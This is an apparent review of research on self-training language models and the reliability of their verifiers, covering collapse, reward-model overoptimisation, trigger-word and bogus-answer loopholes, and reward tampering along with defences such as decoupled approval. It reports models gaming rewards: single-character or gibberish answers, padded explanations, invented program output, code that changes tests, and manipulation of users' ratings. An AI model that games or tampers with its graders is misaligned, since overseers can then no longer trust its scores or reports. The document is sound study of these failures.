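In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a self-training system keep it stable. One Qwen model with 4 billion weights both wrote and solved the problems. Each problem was a Python program with an input, and the solver had to predict the output. The solver was rewarded either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The writer received a higher reward when the solver failed, judged either by the real output or by the output the writer claimed.

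In some runs, a filter admitted a problem to the training set only if the program ran without error and gave the same output twice. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always output a single whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

| Writer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
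|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | Yes | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Yes | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | No | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | No | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | No | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | No | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter, a solver that learned only from agreement did almost as well as one that learned from real outputs, but every Python run without the filter collapsed.

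In the unfiltered runs, solvers rewarded for agreement became unanimous and wrong within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for real outputs also failed, because the writer produced programs whose output varied between runs or depended on how Python displays numbers, which made the "right" answer partly arbitrary. Such programs can't be written in the tiny language, where solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting level.

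Unexpectedly, among the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver collapsed sooner when the writer was judged by real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this writer learned to produce clean, well-structured programs. A solver can more easily give consistent answers to such programs, and its reward measures only consistency, so better problems led it more quickly to confident wrong answers.

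This explanation is uncertain, because Pu and colleagues also say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which would predict the opposite. In the tiny language, the run with the better-informed writer finished at 38% and the other at 18%. The safer conclusion is that giving the writer access to the truth doesn't protect a solver that learns only from agreement.

Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling the data matters more than designing the reward. But their data filter is a source of ground truth, because it runs each program in a Python interpreter to determine whether the problem has a definite answer. The solver never sees that answer, but it trains only on problems that have one.

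Having definite answers can't always prevent collapse, because the problems in DAPO have them too, and majority-vote training still collapsed on those problems. The filtered runs may have avoided collapse partly because they lasted at most 700 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the writer's new problems entered the training set, so the solver trained mostly on old ones, and its progress eventually stalled.

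The filter also has to be strict. The agreement-trained solver still scored 65% in Python when the filter let through 20% of the programs that failed its test, but it scored 0.4% when the filter let through 40%. Admitting even a small share of failed programs did harm when it began partway through training. After 150 steps with a perfect filter, Pu and colleagues started admitting 5% of the failed programs. The solver scored about as well as the fully filtered run until step 400, but by step 500 it scored 48%, compared with 69% for the fully filtered run.

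## What goes wrong when the same weights both answer and grade?

He and colleagues used the same weights to generate and judge Countdown solutions, and the model still improved. On tasks that are harder to judge, some models trained this way have gotten worse while their rewards went up.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Let *w* stand for the shared weights. They determine *P*(*y*), the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and also *R*(*y*), the score that the model gives *y* as verifier. The average reward on a problem is

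*J* = Σ *P*(*y*) *R*(*y*)

where the sum covers all possible answers. Training follows the gradient ∇*J*, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises *J* fastest. Both *P* and *R* depend on *w*, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇*J* = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇*P*(*y*) + Σ *P*(*y*) ∇*R*(*y*)

The first sum, the answer term, makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the second, the grading term, raises the scores of answers the model already gives. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general version of this formula.

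The verifier from the first section accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.48. Improving the generator to 50% raises the reward to 0.55. If the verifier instead starts accepting 30% of wrong answers, the reward rises to 0.54, almost as much, though the answers are no better. A perfect generator would receive an average reward of only 0.90, because this verifier rejects a tenth of right answers, but a verifier that accepts everything gives a reward of 1 for any answer.

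Leniency also weakens the incentive to answer well, because the learning signal shrinks as the false positive rate approaches the true positive rate.

### Why blocking the grading term is not enough

Most reinforcement learning treats each score as a fixed number, which leaves out the grading term. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) keeps both terms, because part of its aim is for the model to learn to make better use of its reasoning. The model writes out that reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the answer to the question.

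Leaving out the grading term achieves little if training still reinforces the grade as part of the model's output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested two small models that wrote an answer and then a grade from 0 to 1, which became the reward. A high grade therefore made both the answer and the grade more likely. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries, measured by word overlap with a reference, was about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when word overlap set the reward.

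Some of that inflation was ordinary overconfidence. In a control condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grades did not affect their reward. On summaries, these grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. When the grades set the reward on an easier task, judging whether a film review was positive, the excess was much smaller, at about 0.20.

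A designer can close this route by reinforcing only the answer and treating the score as fixed. The update to the weights is then η*g*, where *g* is the answer term and η is the learning rate. But the verifier uses the new weights to score the next batch, and its score for any given answer has changed by about

η*g* · ∇*R*(*y*)

This is zero only if the update has no net effect on the verifier's score, which is unlikely when both roles use the same weights. Chen and Pan (2026) make this argument about models that create images in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. The change is a side effect of improving the generator, so it could make the verifier more lenient, stricter or more accurate. Chen and Pan therefore count it as harmful only if the verifier gets worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones.

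Sharing weights may harm training. *Soft-SVeRL* points out that a shared verifier has the generator's biases, so it is likely to be most overconfident about the answers the generator produces most easily. In GRPO, the harm comes when the verifier stops distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Uniform leniency alone would not matter, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the update unchanged.

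### A verifier that says yes to nearly everything

*Soft-SVeRL*, published by researchers at the AI company Cohere in May 2026, shows how far this can go. The researchers used a language model's verdicts to train a model to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A program can check these instructions, so the researchers could measure the model's real performance during training with IFEval, a test of 541 such prompts.

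Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. The model being trained, Command R7B, wrote several responses and then answered the questions about each one. A response earned full reward if it passed every item and partial credit if it passed some.

Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while its measured reward improved. The researchers call this always-yes collapse, because the verifier starts approving almost every item whether or not the response satisfies it. Once every response passes, the generator has nothing left to learn from. That alone would only stop the model from improving, so the 19-point drop suggests that, before the collapse was complete, the verdicts that still differed often favoured the worse response.

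### Keeping a shared verifier honest

The Cohere researchers added several stabilisers. The simplest is repeated voting, in which the model judges each checklist item three or eight times and the share of yes votes decides whether the item passes. A single mistaken verdict therefore matters less.

The researchers also trained the model as a verifier on labelled examples, each with a prompt, a response, a checklist item and the correct verdict. These labels give the verifier a standard that doesn't depend on what the generator currently tends to write. But the labelled responses may not resemble the generator's latest ones, so the researchers added recent responses to the training data, which is called replay. The model labels these by voting eight times on each checklist item. Six or more yes votes count as a pass, three or fewer count as a fail, and the system discards items with four or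 five. Replay trains the verifier on current responses, but it adds no outside information about them.

The last stabiliser is a penalty on yes votes. It comes from the same formula as sharpening, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*R*/β). The new probabilities must add up to one, so if the verifier raises every score by the same amount, none of them changes. Suppose the aim is to adjust the verifier so that a known good answer *y* becomes more probable. The gradient is

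(1/β) × [∇*R*(*y*) − average of ∇*R* over the answers the ideal generator would give]

which raises the score of the good answer and lowers the scores of generated answers in general. The subtraction is what prevents blanket approval from paying off.

The penalty is a rough version of that subtraction. When a response fails at least one checklist item, the penalty makes yes votes on that response's items less likely. Some of those votes are correct, because the response may satisfy the other items, so too strong a penalty makes the verifier reject good work.

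With labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the model reached 74.8% after 100 steps. Its score rose to 75.6% with a penalty a fifth as strong, then to 76.3% with replay added, and finally to 77.0% with eight votes instead of three. Each gain is under a point on a test of 541 prompts, so the evidence that any particular stabiliser helps is weak. These runs were also only a quarter as long as the one that fell to 55.1%, so they don't show whether the full set of stabilisers would prevent collapse over 400 steps.

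### Separation or strength?

The same study also trained the generator with separate verifiers. One was a frozen copy of the starting model, and two were larger open models from OpenAI. IFEval's exact rules provided an upper reference point.

| Verifier | IFEval score (training step) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 73.9% (0) |
| Shared weights, no stabilisers | 55.1% (400) |
| Shared weights, all stabilisers | 77.0% (100) |
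| Frozen copy of the starting model | 73.8% (200) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% (200), 84.2% (500) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% (200), 85.0% (500) |
| Exact rules | 87.2% (200), 88.9% (500) |

The frozen copy shows the effect of separating the verifier without making it stronger. The generator didn't collapse, but it didn't improve either. The run lasted only 200 steps, so the generator might have declined later.

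When the three separate language models are compared at the same step, replacing the frozen copy with GPT-OSS-20B added 8.6 points, and using the larger GPT-OSS-120B added another 1.6. Most of the gain from an outside verifier in this experiment therefore came from using a better judge. Some of it may have come from using another developer's model, which misses different errors, because the comparison changed both at once. The judge's strength also seems to matter in mathematics, where *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that generators fooled better frozen judges less deeply.

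The quality of the checklist also mattered, even with a capable verifier. When GPT-OSS-20B judged responses using checklists written by the starting model instead of DeepSeek-R1, the generator reached only 75.1%, barely better than with no training. When the verifier used the true list of requirements for each prompt, the generator reached 85.9%, close to the result with exact rules.

The stabilised shared verifier did better than the frozen copy, but it had learned from labelled examples and the frozen copy had not. A fairer test would train a separate verifier on the same examples and then freeze it, but the study has no such run. Still, the result shows that shared weights need not lead to collapse within 100 steps if training also corrects the verifier. Other systems have trained both roles successfully by marking each verdict against a reference answer.

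### Shared and frozen verifiers side by side

Chen and Pan ran a cleaner test of weight sharing. Their main model, Scale-RAE, has about 3.9 billion weights and both creates images and answers questions about them. As verifier, it judges whether an image matches the prompt, and the reward is how strongly it favours the word "yes". It reads the image in the compressed form that the generator produces, so the image doesn't have to be rendered before scoring.

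The verifier used the current weights in one version of the experiment and the original weights throughout the other. Both versions trained the same parts of the generator and treated the scores as fixed, so they differed only in which weights calculated the reward. Chen and Pan ran each version five times for 2,000 steps, with a different random seed each time.

Chen and Pan measured the results in several ways that did not influence training. GenEval and DPG-Bench test whether images contain what the prompt asks for. A panel of three separate models, built to predict which images people prefer, also scored the images. Before training, Chen and Pan had assembled 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image. The verifier's ranking score is the probability that it rates a good image above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.

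| Measure | Shared verifier | Frozen verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval | −9.4 points | −7.6 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench | −3.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Verifier's ranking score | 0.812 to 0.630 | 0.812 throughout |

In all ten runs, the verifier's scores rose while the outside panel's scores fell. Chen and Pan call this self-verifier capture. It happened even with a frozen verifier, because the generator could still find images that the verifier overrated. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem in text: self-judged training produced wrong answers that even an unchanged copy of the original judge was more likely to accept.

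Sharing weights therefore did not cause most of the GenEval loss. The extra 1.8 points could be partly due to chance, since averages over five runs in this study typically have a standard error of around one point. The ranking score is much stronger evidence that sharing does harm. With shared weights it fell in every run, to between 0.610 and 0.669, although training never aimed to change the verifier. The frozen verifier's score could not change, because its weights and the test images stayed the same. The shared verifier did worst on near misses, where the bad image was only weakly related to the prompt. Its ranking score there dropped to 0.585, not much better than guessing.

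The gap between the verifier's judgments and the panel's also widened more when the weights were shared. All five shared runs ended with a larger gap than any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance once in 252 times.

Three people compared images from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference about visual quality. But excluding ties, they thought the original model's image matched the prompt better in 68% of comparisons with the frozen version and 74% of comparisons with the shared version. Their most common complaints were about actions, poses and the positions of objects. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead.

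Sharing the weights doesn't always have this effect, and whether it does depends partly on what the verifier judges. In a control experiment, Chen and Pan replaced the question about the prompt with a self-reward based on how well the model could restore an image from a noisy copy. The generated images became less varied, but GenEval scores changed by no more than 0.3 points, and sharing the weights made no measurable difference.

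### How a frozen verifier goes out of date

Chen and Pan also tracked how well the frozen verifier agreed with the outside panel about the generator's latest images. They measured this by the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order and 0 when the rankings have no relation. It fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 by the end.

The verifier had not changed, and it ranked the 300 original pairs as well as before. It had become unreliable because the generator was now making different images. A developer who tested a frozen verifier only on a fixed set of examples would have missed the problem. Part of the drop may be a statistical effect, since training removes many of the images that the verifier scores badly, and judges tend to agree less on how to rank images that all score well.

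Periodically updating the verifier helped only temporarily when Chen and Pan tried it over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they trained the verifier on the generator's current images, using the verifier's own judgements as labels, and then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered after each update and then declined, and its peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. One would expect this if the labels repeat the verifier's existing mistakes. Labels from independent judges might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include them.

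### Locking the verifier and checking a few images

Chen and Pan address the two problems separately. To prevent training from damaging the verifier, they let it change with the generator for the first 250 steps, then save a copy and use only that copy for scoring. The delay is meant to let the verifier adapt to the generator's early changes. With the saved copy, the ranking score fell by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for a fully shared verifier.

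The benefit of waiting is less certain. The panel's scores fell by 0.54 standard deviations with the late lock and 0.58 with a verifier frozen from the start. GenEval fell by 4.6 points with the late lock, compared with 7.6 in the earlier runs with a frozen verifier, but those two figures come from separate sets of runs.

Locking doesn't prevent the generator from exploiting the verifier's existing mistakes, so the outside panel also scores one image in 16. The system chooses these images by comparing the locked verifier's scores with those from the current shared weights. Mistakes common to both cancel out, and a large difference marks an image that the current weights have come to overrate. On about a quarter of steps, when these differences are largest overall, the panel scores the three most suspicious of the group's twelve images. Its scores replace the verifier's, and a simple regression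 uses the corrections to adjust the other nine.

The locked verifier also scores copies of each image with different amounts of added noise, which makes it harder for an image to earn a high reward through one quirk of its final form. The table shows the results of adding these parts one at a time.

| Source of reward | GenEval | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5% | – |
| Locked verifier alone | 44.9% | 2.5 |
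| Locked verifier, with the panel scoring 1 image in 16 | 54.4% | 2.6 |
| The same, with noisy copies | 58.5% | 2.9 |
| The same, with suspicious images chosen for the panel | 60.2% | 2.9 |
| Panel scores every image | 51.5% | 7.4 |
| Separate image-reading model scores every image | 56.0% | 10.4 |

The outside scores produced the largest single gain, turning a loss of 4.6 points into a gain of 4.9. Fewer of these scores were needed when the verifier was locked. Scoring one image in 16 was then enough to keep the panel's average rating close to the starting level, while even one in four was not enough with a shared verifier.

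Penalising the generator for moving too far from the original model, a common alternative, didn't work. Chen and Pan tried six strengths of penalty on the shared version. Weak penalties let the generator exploit the verifier, and strong ones kept it from learning much. The images that the verifier overrated were still typical of what the original model might produce, so distance from that model was a poor way to identify them.

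The repair also worked on Show-o2, an image model with a different design. Its GenEval score fell from 73.0% to 69.4% with a frozen verifier alone and rose to 79.2% with the full system. But Chen and Pan didn't compare shared and frozen verifiers on that model, so the evidence that sharing damages the verifier comes only from Scale-RAE.

When the outside panel scored every image, the GenEval score was only 51.5%, lower than when the panel scored one image in 16. Yet the panel's own scores rose more when it scored every image, by 1.39 standard deviations compared with 0.34 under the full system. This suggests that the generator had begun to exploit the outside judges as well.

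## Does a separate verifier stay reliable while the generator trains against it?

The outside judges in that last experiment shared no weights with the image generator, yet training still seemed to produce images that they overrated. Separate weights don't correct the mistakes a verifier already makes, and reinforcement learning makes the answers the verifier wrongly accepts more common, along with the right ones.

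Training can make a verifier's rare mistake common. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the generator uses that phrase in one answer out of 1,000. A test on typical answers would probably miss this error. But on a question where the generator produces no right answers, each full update of the kind described for majority votes (with β at 1) multiplies the odds that an answer contains the phrase by 2.72. After seven such updates, about half of the answers contain it.

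### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training against an imperfect measure for so long that real performance falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a generator against each small model and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score, which they treated as the true measure of quality, rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

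They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the generator's probabilities have moved from where they started. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that two simple curves fitted the true score. When the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one the small model likes best,

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

and under reinforcement learning,

true score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

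where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how fast the verifier's mistakes catch up. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the first curve peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By *d* = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training, but its true score peaked at about the same divergence as a smaller one's. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early. The generator ended training at a lower divergence, but its true score was no better than it would have been at that divergence without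 the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also worked out what random error alone would do. Suppose the verifier's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then

expected gain in true quality = gain in score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality, so true quality never falls as the score rises. The decline in the experiments therefore needs another explanation, such as noise with a different distribution or the verifier's mistakes depending on what the generator writes.

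Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain is roughly

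σ √(2 × min(*K*, log(*pM*)))

where σ is the spread in answer quality, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a typical prompt. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), moving further from the original model can't help and may do harm. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Raising *pM* from a thousand to a million doubles the useful divergence and increases the largest possible gain by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

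### Accurate on a fixed test, unreliable in training

A verifier that is given the right answer has a much easier task than a reward model, but training against it can still make it unreliable. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems with an answer key. A rule-based program compared each answer with the key, and a small language model rechecked every answer the program rejected, as in TinyV.

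In one run, an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters did the second check. In another, the same model did it after extra training as a verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, this training raised the share of correct answers the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%.

The verifier that scored higher on the fixed test performed worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply, while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply towards the end of the run. The generator had begun to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. At its best, this generator averaged 55.6% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 57.3% with the ordinary model as second checker and 55.0% with the rules alone.

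The answers in the fixed test came from models trying to solve the problems, so presumably few were like "{". Huang, Zeng and colleagues then tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of bogus answer to 471 problems. The specially trained verifier accepted meaningless symbols 30% of the time. The ordinary model accepted them 24% of the time, even though a generator had trained against it without trouble. The researchers suggest that the generator wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a trouble-free run would be weak evidence of how the same verifier would perform against a better generator.

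xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of most kinds of bogus answer. When it supplied the reward in a full training run, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. One possible reason is that xVerify writes no reasoning for a misleading answer to steer. Using a larger model helped less consistently. The general version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights accepted 1.2% of all bogus answers, but the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

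### Weak and strong judges of long answers

Long answers to open questions have no answer key, and a verifier's mistakes in grading them can be hard to spot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. The verifier that decided which criteria an answer met was either GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, or GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger one, depending on the run. Three leading models from different companies checked the results but had no influence on training.

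On answers written before training, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of each.

To see what each verifier was teaching, the researchers looked at the criteria it had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members said the answer did not meet:

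| Verifier | Subject | Wrongly credited, early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% | No upward trend |

By the end, most of the new credits the weak verifier gave were for things the answers hadn't done. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the generator trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion weights, exploited the weak verifier in medicine about as much as the small one did.

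Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

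A panel of leading models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They gave the generator the criteria, had it write answers, and then measured how much less probable those answers were when it wasn't given the criteria. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to meet the criteria without being given them. When the generator trained against the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak verifier's own scores couldn't serve as a warning because they were highest at or near the end of training.

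Judges who used the criteria preferred answers from the generator trained with the strong verifier, but judges who compared overall quality preferred the original model's answers. Training had made answers more complete, which raises scores on most of the criteria, but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. In this case the verifier applied the criteria fairly well, but the criteria were a poor description of a good answer.

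### Which mistakes do the most harm?

A verifier's overall error rate is a poor predictor of its effect on training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one kind of mistake at a time. With the perfect verifier, their two models went from solving about 20% of the problems to about 90%.

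| Mistake added to the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Wrongful rejections did little lasting damage because the generator could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

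Wrongful acceptances were worse because the generator could learn to cause them. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every answer passed within about 50 steps. The generator then stopped improving because there was no difference in reward left to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because each led to a different kind of answer. The generator that learned to say "Certainly" still did the sum properly, while the one that learned to say "python" wrote what looked like a computer program, followed by an invented output.

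Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token phrases. They recorded how common each phrase was before training and whether the answers that contained it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a phrase caused collapse if it was common and associated with worse answers. Rare phrases associated with worse answers usually died out. Phrases associated with better answers tended to produce a plateau, however common they were.

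In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. One-sided errors seem to push the generator towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

Mixing in an exact check can help, but how often it is needed depends on the problem. In the runs that had plateaued, using the exact check on one training step in ten overcame most of the damage. In the runs that had collapsed, occasional checks only slowed the decline, though checking every second step prevented it. Even then, the generator usually kept its trigger word, but it learned to combine the word with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier therefore accepted every answer, and only the exact checks still provided a useful training signal.

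### Measuring a verifier's mistakes before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict the damage. Their task was to explain the decisions of an access-control system, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out exactly which of them mattered to any decision. A good explanation names all of those features and no others.

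The researchers trained language models with about 4 billion weights using either the exact score or one of several flawed versions of it. Before training, they also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The model's true score on new rules began at 0.73, and these are the results of the main set of runs:

| Verifier | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
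|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| One rule out of date | 2–4% | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| 5% random noise | 4% | 0.82 |
| 15% random noise | 14% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| 30% random noise | 31% | 0.64 |
| Checks only that the relevant features appear | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the named features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when verifiers checked whether an explanation included enough, but not whether it included too much. In one example, it named eight features when three had determined the decision. In the first run with the verifier that checked whether the named features settle the decision, that verifier's average score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. Checking only the decision gave the model little to learn from, because it almost always got the decision right and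 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences in reward.

Random noise did considerable damage in this experiment. It applied separately to each of the ten features, so a 15% rate affected about 80% of the explanations, which may explain the apparent conflict with the arithmetic results. Noise did much more damage when the researchers removed a limit on the size of each update, and one such run with 15% noise ended with a true score of only 0.08.

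Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too highly on average, do 2.3 times as much damage per ranking mistake as pessimistic ones. This isn't obvious from the table, where the verifier that checked only for the relevant features and the one with 15% noise made ranking mistakes about equally often, and the noisy one did slightly more harm. The difference appears only after the researchers measure the mistakes again on the training rules and account for the steps from which the model learned nothing. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, optimistic verifiers again did more damage per mistake, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. The "settles the decision" verifier also did less than half as much damage as before.

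Perhaps more usefully, a verifier can give badly wrong scores and still train a model well, as long as it ranks the answers correctly. The verifier with an outdated rule gave scores that were much too low, and a language model judge made some errors, but both trained the model about as well as the exact score did.

### Loopholes that work on every problem

Some loopholes work on many problems. A single "{" was accepted as the answer to many different ones, and "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show why such general loopholes are especially dangerous. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer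 was different for each problem, and in others several or all of the problems shared the same one. The verifier's error rate was the same in every run.

Suppose the verifier accepts 23 as the answer to 6 × 4 but to nothing else. Whenever the model answers 23 to another problem, training makes 23 less likely, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, 23 becomes less likely for 6 × 4 too. If the verifier accepts 23 for every problem, training on the other problems no longer has this corrective effect.

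Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on a single problem, but rose to 16% when one wrong answer worked on all 64. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The 16% is an average over ten runs that varied a lot, and five of them ended below the starting level. With a learning rate three times higher, the increase was much larger and occurred in all ten runs. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered how many problems a wrong answer worked on.

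This affects which of a verifier's mistakes to fix first. In another experiment, every problem had two loopholes, one that worked on every problem and one that worked only on that problem. Closing the general loophole removed exactly as many wrong acceptances as closing all the problem-specific ones, but it left the model 8 points more accurate after training, or 38 points at the higher learning rate. The verifier's scores were above 97% in every case, so they would not have revealed the difference.

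The model had only about 100,000 weights, and Li and colleagues had planted the loopholes in its earlier training. They suggest that this mechanism could explain why some studies find that training amplifies reward hacking and others don't. Nobody has yet measured the mechanism in a large language model.

Shared weights also mean that training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which found that reward hacking learned in real training environments can generalise into broader misalignment. If a verifier wrongly accepts an output, the resulting harm could therefore be one that tests of the original task would never reveal, and a developer would have to look for it in the model's behaviour outside that task.

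### Tampering with the verifier

In the failures described so far, the verifier worked as designed but misjudged an answer. A generator that can act in the world, for example by editing files or sending messages, might also earn rewards by interfering with the verifier itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this problem. In programming, a generator can deceive the verifier by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job, or tamper with it by writing code that changes the tests.

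A generator can also tamper with a human verifier. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant could raise its ratings by becoming more useful or by gradually making the user easier to please.

They propose separating what the agent does from what it gets feedback on. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current probabilities. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and trains only on that feedback.

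Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating comes next, which deserves 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so the agent learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent chooses which action to take and which action to ask about independently, with equal chances. It presses the button half the time, whichever action it asks about, so the button adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, the same difference of 1 as if the button had no effect on ratings.

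The proof of this result assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might query. The approach can also tolerate some other kinds of tampering. If the agent breaks the tests so that everything passes, queries made while they are broken provide no useful feedback, but queries at other times still move the agent toward the right behavior. The approach fails if the damage is permanent, because no accurate feedback is left.

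The supervisor also has to judge an action without seeing its results, while taking its long-term consequences into account. In a simulated 3D world where the feedback met these conditions, ordinary agents learned to tamper, but agents with decoupled feedback did not.

Decoupling does not protect against deception. If the verifier would wrongly approve an answer, it makes the same mistake when the agent only asks about that answer. Decoupling also fails when an answer contains an instruction to mark it correct, because the interference comes from the text under review.

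### Can training collapse even with exact grading?

A model can also get worse when nothing is wrong with its rewards. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen models to write programs and rewarded each program according to whether it passed when run. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This isn't reward hacking, because training lowered the score it was meant to raise.

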